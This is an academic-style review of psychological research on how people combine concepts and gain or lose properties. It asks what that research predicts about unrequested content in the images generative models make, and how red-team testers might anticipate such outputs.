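# What research on human conceptual combination predicts about unforeseen outputs of generative models

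## What is conceptual combination, and when is an output unforeseen?

Conceptual combination means forming a new concept from two or more familiar ones. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Most people picture an apple as red and shiny, but someone who has never thought about peeled apples can read "peeled apple" and know at once that it is white, damp and about to turn brown. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how combinations gain and lose properties in this way, and how much of the change someone could predict from the two concepts taken separately.

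Generative models also have to combine concepts, and they too produce outputs with properties that nobody asked for. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture that Google's Gemini made from the sentence "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". The picture shows the coach, but also a tiger on the team's emblem and another on a banner. The sentence mentions neither an emblem nor a banner, and the tiger is there only to describe the coach's temper. Still, the picture is coherent, and a viewer who had not read the sentence would have no reason to find it odd.

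### Concepts, properties and prototypes

In this field, a concept is the knowledge a person uses to recognise a kind of thing and reason about it. A property is anything people believe to be true of a concept, such as "has gills" for fish. Many psychologists write "attribute" or "feature" instead. Wisniewski and Gentner (1991), for example, use both words for any property of an object that is part of the concept of that object.

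The psychologist James Hampton points out in *Thinking Intuitively* that some of the properties people list for a concept hold of the whole category (birds have feathers), some only of typical members (cats have tails) and some of a minority (dogs bite postal workers). People do not usually say which kind each property is. A prototype summarizes the properties typical of a concept's members, and people compare new items against it. A robin matches the bird prototype closely and a penguin matches it poorly, though both are birds. On this view, a thing belongs to a category when it has enough of the typical properties, and often no single property is essential.

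Most combinations in this literature are noun phrases with two parts, a head and a modifier. The head names the kind of thing and the modifier narrows it. In "pet fish", "fish" is the head and "pet" is the modifier. The head usually comes last in English, which is why a houseboat is a boat and a boathouse is a building. But it can also come first, as "egg" does in "egg in the batter", an example from *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

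Modifiers narrow the meaning of a noun in quite different ways. A pet fish is both a pet and a fish, so the phrase picks out the overlap of two categories. School furniture is furniture but not a school, so the reader has to supply some other relation between the two words. Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, concentrates on overlaps and uses clumsy but unambiguous wordings, such as "birds which are also pets", to force that reading.

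### Does the whole follow from the parts?

A meaning is compositional if the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined fully determine it. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore hold that concepts must be compositional. A person who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary hates John" the first time they encounter it, which is hard to explain unless the words have fixed meanings and the grammar determines how those meanings combine.

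Prototypes do not always combine compositionally, and the standard example is the pet fish. Hampton (2017) retells the argument in *Compositionality and Concepts*. A goldfish is close to everyone's idea of a pet fish, but it has little in common with typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or typical fish, such as cod and trout. Combining the typical pet with the typical fish therefore does not produce a goldfish. Fodor and Lepore conclude that concepts cannot be prototypes. Hampton instead keeps prototypes and gives up strict compositionality. He argues that when the contents of two concepts overlap or interact, the parts and their arrangement will not always determine what the phrase applies to.

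A defender of compositionality can answer that living in a bowl is a fact about pet fish, not part of what "pet fish" means. That may be right as a theory of meaning, but it is less helpful for predicting what a drawing of a pet fish will contain, because a drawing has to show the fish in some setting.

### Inherited, cancelled and emergent properties

Hampton describes what happens to properties when concepts combine by asking whether a property is true of each part and whether it is true of the combination. His full scheme has separate rows for a property true of one part, of the other, or of both, but the outcomes have the same names in all three rows, so they can be merged into one. The table below shows the resulting scheme, with two rows and two columns, for "peeled apple".

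| | True of the combination | False of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| **True of at least one part** | Inherited: "sweet" | Cancelled: "red" |
| **True of neither part** | Emergent: "white" | Correctly false: "has gills" |

By default, a combination inherits the properties of its parts. Apples are sweet, and so is a peeled apple. If a property holds of every member of a category, it must also hold of every subset, so if all fish have gills, then pet fish and Scottish fish have gills. Properties can be cancelled (Hampton calls this "inheritance failure") because much of what people say about a category is only generally true. Not all apples are red, so a peeled apple can lack that property without contradiction. Even "has a skin", which seems true of all apples, is false of a peeled one.

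"White" is the interesting entry, and a slightly awkward one. Anyone who has bitten into an apple knows that the flesh is white, so one could say that the property was there all along. Song and colleagues nevertheless count it as emergent, since people do not describe an apple as white and "peeled" does not suggest the colour either. The label therefore depends on what people hold true of the parts, and it is no guarantee of surprise. A person who had never seen a peeled apple could work out the colour by thinking about what lies under the skin. (AI researchers also write of "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow. The two uses have nothing to do with each other.)

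Peeling affects only what is true of the apple, but a combination can cancel properties of both concepts. In Hampton's example, pet birds lose "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds, and they gain "lives in cages" and "talks". How often combinations gain properties varies a lot with the kind of concept.

### Models and the people who test them

A generative model is an AI system, trained on a very large collection of existing text or pictures, that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. Users normally deal with a larger system that includes the model. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model, which does the combining, from the system around it, which may filter the prompt, add to it, or check the finished image. Huang and colleagues note that commercial image generators rewrite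 the user's prompt before drawing, and most do not reveal the new wording, so an unrequested object may come from words the user never typed.

Red-teaming means deliberately searching a system for harmful or unwanted outputs before others encounter them. The practice comes from security work, where one team plays the attacker. In AI, red teams often look for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming still covers only a narrow range of risks, mostly those that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy.

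### Three senses of "unforeseen"

An output can contain things nobody requested and still be predictable. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a prompt for "a bowl of apples", which may also produce oranges, and a prompt for "a horse", which may repeatedly produce a rider as well. A user who has seen the rider several times will expect it again. So "unforeseen" needs its own definition, and people use the word for at least three conditions that are easy to confuse.

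A combination may be rare or missing in the training data even though anyone can say what it should look like. The nearest well-known example is "a tea cup of iced coke". *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that leading image models of late 2023 put the drink in a glass, which the prompt does not mention, and attributes this to the training pictures, in which iced coke usually comes in a glass. The correct image is simply a tea cup with cola and ice in it, and a tester can specify the case in six words. The same is true of many of the prompts in *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), such as a Japanese tea ceremony with coffee, or Goldilocks asleep with four bears.

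"Rare or missing" is as far as the evidence usually goes. Zhao and colleagues give reason to think that the pairing is unusual, and do not establish that it never occurs. Training collections are enormous and companies seldom publish them, so researchers fall back on substitutes. To keep out stock phrases that a model might have memorised, Song and colleagues drop every phrase that appears in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They then check how unusual the remaining phrases are with a standard measure of association between two words $w$ and $c$, pointwise mutual information:

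$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the two words appear together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they appeared together only by chance. A score of zero therefore means no association. In Google's collection of scanned books, the phrases average −1.03, or roughly half as often as chance would predict, while two-word entries in ConceptNet average 5.78, or about 55 times as often. These scores are decent evidence that the phrases are rare, but they cannot show that they are absent from a model's training set, because the calculation leaves out any phrase with a count of zero and the scanned books are not the training set. Absence would also need to be defined, since it could mean that the training set lacks the exact phrase, the two objects in one picture, or any cold drink in any tea cup.

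**No tester had listed it.** The fierce coach is the better example here. Tigers are common on team emblems, so the training data almost certainly contains plenty of them. The picture is also easy to explain afterwards, since coaches have teams, teams have emblems, and emblems often show fierce animals. But the usual tests, as Huang and colleagues describe them, require only that things in the prompt appear and that things outside it do not. Neither requirement covers something named in the prompt but not meant to appear in the image, so an image with a stray tiger counts as correct.

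Whether an output meets this condition depends on who has looked for it and when. The tiger stopped meeting it once Huang and colleagues published their prompts. An output can also meet the condition when every part of it is on the list. Michigan Public (2023) reported on a researcher who found that an image generator could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but had trouble when asked for both. When asked for doctors helping children in Africa, it sometimes put giraffes and elephants beside the doctors. A tester who tried each group on its own would have passed the system. Zhang and colleagues think that harmful combinations of harmless things are especially hard to list in advance, because the harm comes from social or cultural meanings, which keep changing.

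**The properties could not be derived from the parts.** Pet birds talk. This fact appears in many books and web pages, and any tester could write it down. But Hampton argues that no one could derive it from knowledge of pets in general and birds in general, however extensive. It is true because people happened to tame parrots and mynah birds. People know it from actual pet birds, and they draw on that knowledge once the phrase has brought those birds to mind. Hampton calls the effect of this familiar-instance knowledge "extensional feedback".

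"Lives in cages" is just as emergent under the two-by-two scheme, but a person who had never encountered a pet bird might infer it. Birds can fly far and are hard to catch, so the owner needs a way to keep one at home. Hampton adds that the same person might instead infer that pet birds have clipped wings. Reasoning from the parts can thus produce a short list of candidates without identifying the correct one, so derivability is a matter of degree. A short list may be enough for someone trying to anticipate problems.

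### From people to models

The psychological research bears mainly on the last of these conditions, and it applies to models in two different ways. A model may combine the concepts properly and reproduce a property the combination really has, as when it draws a peeled apple white. Knowing which combinations gain properties, and what kind, would then be directly useful. Or the model may fail to combine the concepts and fall back on a pattern from its training, as with the glass of iced coke. Findings about people help with such failures only if models fail where people do, or for similar reasons, which is not a safe assumption.

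The question is how far testers can use findings on human conceptual combination to identify outputs of generative models that they have failed to foresee. The answer depends partly on whether models add and drop properties under the same conditions as people do when combining concepts. It also depends on whether these findings would help testers find anything that they cannot already find with benchmarks of compositional generalization, which check how a model handles familiar parts in arrangements that it did not see in training.

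## How do people work out the meaning of a new combination?

Hardly anyone has seen a striped apple, yet most people could say which of two pictures shows the better example of one. They cannot have stored a prototype for every possible phrase, so they must build one when they need it from what they know about stripes and apples. Psychologists disagree about whether people also draw on other knowledge, such as what they know about orchards, paint and plant disease. If the two concepts are enough, anyone who knows them could calculate the result in advance, but the use of other knowledge would make that calculation much harder.

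### Overlapping sets

An early formal answer comes from fuzzy-set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In ordinary set theory a thing either belongs to a set or does not. A fuzzy set gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which suits prototypes. To combine two concepts, the theory takes the overlap of the two sets, and a thing's score in the overlap is the lower of its two separate scores. For an animal $x$ and the concepts pet ($P$) and fish ($F$), this minimum rule is:

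$$c_{P\&F}(x)=\min\big(c_P(x),\,c_F(x)\big)$$

Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, illustrate the scores with a dog and a guppy. The dog scores .90 as a pet and .05 as a fish, so it gets the lower score, .05, as a pet fish, which seems right. The guppy scores .70 as a pet and .80 as a fish, so it gets .70 as a pet fish. But most people would say a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a fish. Changing the numbers does not help, because the lower of two scores can't exceed either one. Osherson and Smith had raised this counterexample in 1981, and it became the pet fish problem that Fodor and Lepore later used against prototypes in general.

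Smith and Osherson's 1981 argument rested on their own intuitions, so they then collected ratings. They showed 48 pictures to three groups of 20 people, who rated on a ten-point scale how well each picture fitted a description. One group rated the fit to an adjective ("brown"), another to a noun ("apple"), and the third to the whole phrase ("brown apple"). Where the adjective counted against the noun, as brown does for apples, pictures that fitted the phrase averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the phrase. The minimum rule predicts a phrase rating of about 3.54. Ratings for phrases like "red apple" also exceeded the minimum, but only by about a point.

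Other simple rules also have problems. Multiplying two scores between 0 and 1 gives a number lower than the minimum. An average lies between the two scores, but the observed rating was above both. Taking the higher score works well for phrases like "red apple" but not for "brown apple", and it would leave fuzzy-set theory with no obvious way to handle "or".

A defender of fuzzy sets could object that ratings for a single concept and for a combination may not be on the same scale, a doubt that Medin and Shoben (1988) mention in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*. A rating of 8 out of 10 for a brown apple may just mean "good, as brown apples go". But the overlap account also has trouble with plain category membership, where scales do not matter. In one of Hampton's studies, people agreed that a blackboard is a fairly good example of school furniture, and also that it is not furniture.

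### Changing one dimension at a time

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) set out their selective modification model in full in *Combining Prototypes*. In this model, the head concept supplies a prototype and the modifier changes one part of it.

In this model, a prototype groups properties by dimension, so that red and green are both values of colour. Each value has votes, which reflect how often people meet that value and how noticeable it is. Each dimension has a weight, which reflects how much it helps people tell the thing from similar things. The adjective "red" selects the colour dimension, moves all the colour votes to red and raises the weight of colour. The weight rises because the task changes from telling apples from other fruit, such as oranges, to telling red apples from green ones.

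The table gives the model's standard example, with numbers that Smith and colleagues made up for illustration.

| Dimension | Weight in "apple" | Votes in "apple" | Weight in "red apple" | Votes in "red apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | 2 | red 30 |
| Shape | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 |
| Texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 |

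To predict how typical a particular apple will seem, the model compares its votes with those of the prototype, using a similarity rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Shared votes count for the apple and unshared votes count against it:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(P,I)=\sum_i v_i\,\big[a\,s_i-b\,p_i-c\,q_i\big]$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight of dimension $i$, $s_i$ is the number of votes that the prototype $P$ and the individual apple $I$ share on that dimension, $p_i$ is the number only the prototype has, and $q_i$ is the number only the apple has. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the importance of each kind of vote, and all equal 1 in the example.

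An apple with 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth scores about 21 against the "apple" prototype, which is the sum of 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) for colour, 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) for shape and 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) for texture. Against "red apple", colour alone contributes 2 × 30, and the total rises to about 66. A brown apple scores −54 as an apple and 66 as a brown apple. Both apples therefore fit their phrases better than the plain noun, and the brown one gains much more (120 against 45), as in the ratings.

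To test their model, Smith and colleagues asked 30 students to list properties of 15 fruits and another 30 to do the same for 15 vegetables. They counted each mention of a property as a vote, and weighted each dimension by how well it separated fruits from vegetables. They then predicted how typical each item would seem of phrases such as "red vegetable" and "long fruit", and compared the predictions with ratings from 30 more students. For the four vegetable phrases, the average correlation was .88. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", probably because hardly any of the fruits were white or long. Two further studies used only "red" and "round", with average correlations of .94 and .81.

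These results are good partly because Smith and colleagues chose the three constants and the size of the boost to the adjective's dimension to fit the ratings, although the votes came from a separate task. The best-fitting boost ranged from 2.7 in one study to 39 in another. The data therefore support the idea that colour matters more for "red fruit" than for "fruit", but they don't show how much more.

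The model also handles some adverbs. It multiplies the red votes in "red fruit" by a number above 1 for "very", by a number between 0 and 1 for "slightly", and by zero or less for "non". Its predictions get worse as phrases get longer, with the average correlation falling from .91 with no adverb to .76 with one and about .56 with two. Some of that decline occurs because raters agreed less with each other about phrases such as "very slightly red fruit".

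The model's weak point is its assumption that everything else stays the same. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a brown apple is usually more shrivelled and less sweet than a red one. They also list phrases the model cannot yet handle. A fake apple keeps the colour and shape of an apple but loses its taste, texture and origin. "Upside-down fruit" refers to orientation, a dimension that the fruit prototype probably does not include. The peeled apple causes a similar difficulty. "Peeled" does not name a colour, so a rule that moves votes to the value the adjective names will not turn the apple white.

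### Wooden spoons and straight boomerangs

Medin and Shoben tested the assumption that an adjective changes only the dimension it names. They asked students to rate how typical various things were, using adjectives that tend to go together in the world. Students rated a metal spoon as a better example of a spoon (7.54) than a wooden spoon (4.77). If "large" changes only size, the metal spoon should also be the better example of a large spoon. But it scored 4.69 and the wooden spoon scored 8.23, presumably because people know that wooden spoons are for stirring pots and tend to be big. Similar reversals occurred for 19 of the 20 nouns in the experiment.

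One fix would be to store a link between material and size in the spoon prototype. Medin and Shoben doubt that this works in general, because people would need a vast number of links, many of which hold only for particular nouns. Larger animals usually live longer, for example, but among dogs the smaller ones do.

A second experiment shows how much the noun matters. Students saw three phrases that differed only in the adjective and chose the two that were most alike. For hair, 73% paired white with grey, but for clouds, 57% paired grey with black. Hair goes grey and then white with age, while grey and black clouds both mean a storm. A model that compares only colour votes would pair the colours the same way for both nouns.

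Medin and Shoben also looked at properties that people think nearly every member of a category has. Almost all of their raters estimated that no more than one in a hundred bananas is straight, and likewise for boomerangs. Another group rated how well each belonged to its category on a scale from 0 to 10. The straight banana got 3.79 and the straight boomerang 1.14. People believe that a boomerang's curve makes it return, whereas a banana's curve has no particular function. The ratings differed in the direction Medin and Shoben expected for 14 of 15 such pairs. A combination can therefore remove some near-universal properties with little effect on category membership, while removing others takes the thing out of the category. How common a property is does not predict which will happen.

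Smith and colleagues can fairly reply that most people have used a wooden spoon and may remember how big it was. Such familiar-instance knowledge would reveal little about how people combine two concepts for the first time. But this reply does not work for the straight boomerang, because hardly any of the raters thought straight boomerangs existed.

### Filling in from background knowledge

Gregory Murphy's account starts from the idea that people may combine concepts using the same kind of reasoning that they use to explain why boomerangs are curved. To understand his example "apartment dog", a reader has to realise that "apartment" refers to where the dog lives, not to its size or what it eats. The reader can then infer that such a dog is smaller, quieter and better behaved than most. These extra properties aren't part of the concept of a dog or of an apartment, so they have to come from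 knowing about neighbours, thin walls and landlords.

Murphy keeps the idea that a modifier fills a slot in the head, much as "red" fills the colour slot of "apple". He adds that people use background knowledge to choose the slot, then elaborate the result until it makes sense. His evidence includes properties that people listed for combinations. Medin and Shoben cite one of these findings: people listed "cooked in a pie" for sliced apples, although it is not a property of apples or of sliced things in general. Selective modification has no step that could produce this emergent property.

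The account is hard to test because it specifies little about which knowledge people use, so almost any meaning can be justified after the fact by choosing knowledge that explains it. Medin and Shoben, who favour a similar approach, admit they are a long way from a model as detailed as selective modification. Smith and colleagues also point out that the usual examples are pairs of nouns, and that their own model may be adequate for many phrases with an adjective.

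### Learning from earlier phrases

A reader of "red apple" knows that "red" describes the apple's colour, but in a noun pair such as "mountain stream", nothing specifies how the mountain and the stream are connected. Gagné and Shoben (1997), in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations*, propose that readers choose from a list of 16 general relations. For example, a mountain stream is located in the mountains, while a mountain magazine is about them. Their theory is called CARIN, short for "competition among relations in nominals".

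The relations compete, and those used most often with the modifier have an advantage. If "mountain" usually indicates location when it begins a phrase, readers will find that relation quickly in "mountain stream" and take longer to interpret "mountain magazine". In two experiments, Gagné and Shoben found that people interpreted a phrase more easily when it used a relation that was common for its modifier. In another experiment, they checked that the result did not come from the individual words.

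CARIN requires much less knowledge than Murphy's account. In principle, a large enough collection of phrases beginning with "mountain" would suffice to rank the possible relations. But the head noun matters too. Maguire, Maguire and Cater (2010), in *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds*, cite research in which the regularities belong to pairs of categories rather than single words. A reader who knows that magazines have subjects and streams don't can guess the right relation in "mountain magazine" or "mountain stream" without counting any phrases.

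Psychologists have also asked whether relations exist in the mind separately from the words. If they do, using a relation once should make it easier to use again. Gagné's later work found this effect only when the two phrases shared a word or had similar ones. Jia, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Semantic Relation Priming Is Not Constituent-Specific*, tested for it with 32 students, who judged whether a series of Chinese compounds made sense. Before "wristwatch", a student might see "neck ring", which also pairs a body part with something worn on it, or "silk stockings", which names a material. Students responded faster after a compound with the same relation, and their brain activity differed 300 to 450 milliseconds after the word appeared. The effect's size did not reliably depend on whether the compounds shared a word. However, the main test pooled all the pairs, so the evidence is weaker for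 pairs with no shared word. The compounds were also existing words, which people may recognise without working out their meaning.

### Two ways to read "feather luggage"

Some phrases do not fit a list of relations well. An elephant ant is probably just a big ant, not one that is near an elephant, made of elephant or meant for one. According to the CARIN model, readers try the ordinary relations first and settle for "an ant that is like an elephant in some way" only when those fail. If so, people should interpret phrases this way fairly rarely, and take longer when they do.

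Edward Wisniewski thinks that property interpretation is a separate process, not a fallback. Wisniewski and Gentner suggest that an "elephant tie" could be a tie that circus elephants wear or a tie with a picture of an elephant on it. Both are relation interpretations, because they involve a whole elephant. Reading "elephant ant" as a big ant is a property interpretation, because it uses only the elephant's size. Wisniewski argues that people reach property interpretations by comparing the two concepts, finding a dimension that both have, and replacing the head noun's value with the modifier's. This should be easiest when the concepts are similar. Wisniewski and Bradley Love found that people arrive at property interpretations faster than relation interpretations when the nouns are very similar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that property interpretations are a last resort.

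Choi and Yoon (2021), in *Asymmetric Underlying Mechanisms of Relation-Based and Property-Based Noun–Noun Conceptual Combination*, tried to detect the replacement as it happened. Their main examples are "feather luggage", meaning light luggage, and "piano blanket", meaning a blanket that covers a piano. If people understand "feather luggage" by replacing heavy with light, "light" should be more active in their minds than "heavy" just after they read the phrase. "Piano blanket" should show no such difference, because the reader needs both the piano and the covering.

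The study used 40 invented compounds, 20 property compounds and 20 relation compounds, and a check with a small group found that people mostly read them as intended. The list has "feather backpack" instead of the luggage example. In the first experiment, 200 people recruited online saw a compound and decided whether it made sense. Immediately afterwards, they saw a string of letters and decided whether it was a word. Psychologists use this task because people recognise a word faster if its meaning is already active. After a property compound, the word was either the modifier's property ("light") or the property it should replace ("heavy"). After a relation compound, it was either a part of the modifier ("keyboard") or what the head does ("cover").

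| Average response time | Word linked to the modifier | Word linked to the head |
|---|---|---|
| After property compounds, such as "feather luggage" | 0.80 s | 0.85 s |
| After relation compounds, such as "piano blanket" | 0.76 s | 0.75 s |

The 0.05-second gap for property compounds was statistically reliable, while relation compounds showed no reliable gap. The differences disappeared when Choi and Yoon showed people only a single noun before the word, so it is unlikely that words like "heavy" are just slower to read.

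The second experiment, with 400 people, tested whether the effect depends on combining the concepts. Half of the participants judged whether each compound made sense, as before. The other half judged only whether both parts were real words. The gap for property compounds reappeared in the first group (0.77 seconds versus 0.83) but not in the second (0.69 versus 0.70).

This fits Wisniewski's account, but the evidence is less firm than one would like. Choi and Yoon discarded 37% of the responses in the first experiment and about half in the second, mostly because people found no meaning for a compound or got an answer wrong. The test of whether the gap depended on the task fell just short of significance (p = .073). They also didn't ask people what they thought each compound meant, because asking would have interfered with the timing. The results for relation compounds are even harder to interpret,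 because they were equally flat whether or not people had combined anything.

It is also unclear whether "light" becomes more active or "heavy" less so. People recognised "light" and its counterparts more slowly after combining the nouns than after merely checking them, though the two groups had different tasks, so comparing them is risky. Suppression of "heavy" would explain the gap between "light" and "heavy" equally well. Choi and Yoon mention that Gagné and Thomas Spalding similarly found that properties of the head become harder to reach for a while when they conflict with the compound. Cancelling a property may therefore take some effort.

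The data don't settle whether people turn to property interpretations only as a last resort. In both experiments, people took slightly longer to make sense of property compounds than relation compounds (1.83 seconds against 1.73 in the first). CARIN predicts a difference in this direction, but neither difference was reliable.

### Choosing among many meanings

Most of this research examines how people reach one meaning, but a new phrase can have several. Fintan Costello and Mark Keane start from that fact. In their constraint theory, people consider candidate meanings of any kind, whether based on a relation or a property, and prefer the one that best satisfies three constraints. A good meaning is diagnostic, which means it uses a property that sets the concepts apart from other things. It is also plausible, describing something that could exist given what people know, and informative, conveying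 more than the head alone would.

The first constraint conflicts with Wisniewski's theory. He expects people to transfer a property that corresponds to one the head already has. Costello and Keane expect them to transfer the modifier's most distinctive property, whether or not it corresponds to one of the head's, and their own experiments favoured distinctiveness. The second constraint is less satisfying because people may need any fact about the world to judge whether a meaning is plausible. The theory therefore gives background knowledge a role but doesn't limit it much more than Murphy does.

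### One compound, six theories

Choi and Yoon's list includes "cactus fish", which they note could mean a prickly fish or a fish that eats cactus. Few readers will have come across the phrase before, so memory of real examples should not matter much. The table shows what each theory implies for this phrase.

| Theory | What happens to "cactus fish" | Meaning that comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-set overlap | Nothing is both a cactus and a fish, so everything scores close to zero | None |
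| Selective modification | If "cactus" acts like the adjective "prickly", all the texture votes move to prickly | A prickly fish, ordinary in every other way |
| Background knowledge (Murphy) | Cactus could fill the slot for food, habitat or appearance, and the reader picks what makes sense | No fixed order, but the winner gains details, such as being hard to pick up |
| CARIN | Relations compete according to earlier phrases beginning with "cactus" | A relation, such as a fish that lives near cacti, with a fish like a cactus as the last resort |
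| Relation or property (Wisniewski) | A comparison gives prickly in place of slippery, and an imagined scene gives a fish eating a cactus | Either, with the prickly fish gaining if the two seem alike |
| Constraint theory | Prickly is distinctive of cacti, possible for a fish and not true of most fish | A prickly fish |

In the small trial that Choi and Yoon ran before their experiments, all the interpretations of "cactus fish" were property interpretations. They had picked the compound with that reading in mind, so the result is unsurprising, but it still helps separate the theories. The overlap account is clearly wrong here. Selective modification gets the right answer only after someone has decided that "cactus" should mean "prickly", which is most of what a theory needs to explain. Constraint theory explains that choice, and it also explains why few people would suggest a green fish,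 since being green doesn't distinguish cacti from most other plants.

The result does not necessarily refute CARIN. Readers may have considered "a fish that lives near cacti" and rejected it because cacti grow in dry places, where fish do not live. But in that case they used their knowledge of deserts to reject the meaning, rather than a count of earlier phrases.

### How much knowledge, and when?

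All of these theories require some knowledge of the world, since even the votes for red in "apple" record a fact about apples. They differ over when and how people use facts that are not part of either concept. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may start with fast selective modification and then draw more slowly on general knowledge when they need it, though they allow that the two might be interleaved. Murphy's examples suggest that people must use knowledge from the start, since someone who does not know how dogs and apartments go together cannot tell which dimension to change. In CARIN, people first use their experience of earlier phrases to choose a relation, then use that relation to infer further details. In constraint theory, people use knowledge to judge the candidate meanings.

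The experiments do not settle the timing. Typicality ratings measure people's final judgments, not the process that produced them. Choi and Yoon measured activation only after people had decided that a compound made sense, a decision that took well over a second on average. Jia and colleagues recorded much earlier activity, but they studied relations in existing words such as "wristwatch", whose meanings people may store whole.

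There is better evidence about how much knowledge people use to interpret a phrase than about when they use it. Medin and Shoben found that knowledge affected the interpretation of even simple colour adjectives, which selective modification should explain best. Predicting the final meaning of a phrase requires the relevant knowledge, but doesn't require settling when people use it.

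## How often do combined concepts gain new properties?

Published figures for emergent properties range from none, for pairs of personality traits, to more than 40% of what people said about a set of impossible objects. Some kinds of combination seem to gain more new properties than others, but the studies counted different things and divided by different totals, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

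In most of the studies, some people list properties of each part and of the combination. Other people then rate every property on the merged list, once for each part and once for the combination. The researchers use these ratings to decide which properties are emergent.

### Categories that share members

In a 1987 study, Hampton used pairs of overlapping everyday categories, such as sports and games, or pets and birds. Raters judged how important each property was to a category. Of the 174 properties, 11 were unimportant to both categories but important to the combination in at least one wording ("birds which are pets" or "pets which are birds"). Only three were important in both wordings: pet birds are small and live in cages, and sports that are also games have spectators.

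Only 37 of the 174 properties were unimportant for both parts and so could be emergent. Three of them (8%) were, or 11 (30%) if emerging under one wording is enough. Dividing the three by all 174 gives less than 2%, which is misleading because the other 137 properties were already important for at least one part.

It also matters that people rated each property's importance, not its truth. One of the 11 properties is that pet birds have claws, but nearly all birds have claws, so the combination did not gain them. Claws presumably became more important because an owner has to handle the bird. Hampton also warns that raters may have judged "is small" and "is large" by a different standard of size for each category. He concludes that these combinations offer little evidence of creative thinking.

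A later experiment asked raters what proportion of a main category, such as vehicles, and of a narrower category defined with a negative, such as "vehicles which are not machines", had a property. If no vehicles have a property, no vehicles of a particular kind can have it either. For 51 properties, the typical estimate for the main category was 0%. For the narrower category, 24 of these stayed at 0%, but six rose to 10% or more. For example, raters thought that no vehicles were natural, but that 35% of vehicles which are not machines were natural.

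Hampton thinks that people widen the category when they read the whole phrase. "Vehicle" alone brings cars and lorries to mind, while "vehicles which are not machines" makes people think of any means of transport. Dwellings that are not buildings may remind them of tents. This explanation does not obviously account for the largest increase, from 0% to 52.5%, for "have a nose" among birds that are not pets.

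### Traits and social groups

Combinations that describe people give very different results depending on whether the parts are traits or social groups. In a 1990 study that Hampton summarises, Sarah Hampson asked people how likely various behaviours were for someone with one trait or with two. Some pairs of traits went together, such as unsociable and unfriendly, and others clashed, such as thorough and haphazard. For the clashing pairs, people rejected nine of the 25 behaviours that they had thought likely for at least one of the traits. But neither kind of pair produced an emergent behaviour, even though Hampson had encouraged people to imagine what someone with clashing traits would do.

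Concepts of social groups combine differently. Kunda, Miller and Claire (1990) asked people to describe a Harvard-educated carpenter. Some wrote about dropping out of college or becoming disillusioned with business, and others about an ambition to make finely designed furniture. These properties are not typical of Harvard graduates or carpenters. People seem to have invented them to explain how one person could be both. The study relied largely on people's own descriptions, so it gives good examples of emergence but no rate to compare with Hampton's.

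Hastie, Schroeder and Weber (1990), in *Creating complex social conjunction categories from simple categories*, tried to measure how often combined concepts gain new properties. Students rated social groups and their combinations on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. A combination's rating counted as emergent if it fell at least one step outside the range of the same student's ratings for the two separate groups. According to Hampton, 23% of ratings were emergent when the groups were compatible, as with a feminist social worker, and 33% were when the groups clashed, as with a feminist bank teller.

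Neither percentage measures how often new properties appear. If someone gives feminists and social workers the same score for warmth, a feminist social worker only has to score one step higher to count as out of range. The rater may just have been inconsistent, and "even warmer" is more of an old property than a new one anyway. The difference between 23% and 33% is more informative. Matching groups tend to get similar scores, which leaves a narrow range that is easy to miss by accident. Random inconsistency should therefore produce more out-of-range ratings for matching groups than for clashing ones, but the clashing groups had more.

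Hutter and Wood (2014), in *Applying individuation to conflicting social categories*, counted traits instead of collecting ratings. They gave 82 students two minutes to describe each of three people, such as a woman, a bricklayer and a female bricklayer. A trait was emergent if a student listed it for the combination but for neither part. Students listed an average of 1.48 emergent traits for a female bricklayer or a male nurse, along with 6.16 traits they had already used for the parts. The averages for a male bricklayer or a female nurse were 0.82 and 8.10. The difference in emergent traits was only marginally reliable (p = .08). The method may also count too many traits as emergent, since a student might think bricklayers are tough but not write it down.

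### Socialist stockbrokers

Hampton, Dillane and colleagues (2010), in *Conjunctions of Social Categories Considered from Different Points of View*, used the two-step method again with four pairs of British social groups that rarely go together: socialist and stockbroker, Conservative supporter and trade unionist, Oxford graduate and factory worker, and rugby player and man who knits. Thirty people listed properties, and 96 others rated how well each one fitted. Everyone had to imagine the point of view of one of the two groups, so a person might describe a socialist stockbroker as a socialist or a stockbroker would.

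A property was false of both parts in 63 cases, counting each property once for each point of view. In 22 of these cases (35%), it was true of the combination. These included 18 of the 33 negative properties but only four of the 30 positive ones.

Some of the 22 cases are more surprising than others. In seven of them the property was "unconventional", "confused" or "strange", which people could say of almost anyone who belongs to two rival groups. Other properties depend on the particular pair of groups. A graduate who worked in a factory was lazy or disaffected, or had perhaps had a breakdown, from the Oxford graduate's point of view, and was a failure and an under-achiever from the factory worker's. Someone predicting these descriptions could have guessed that people would look for an explanation, probably an unkind one, but not which one.

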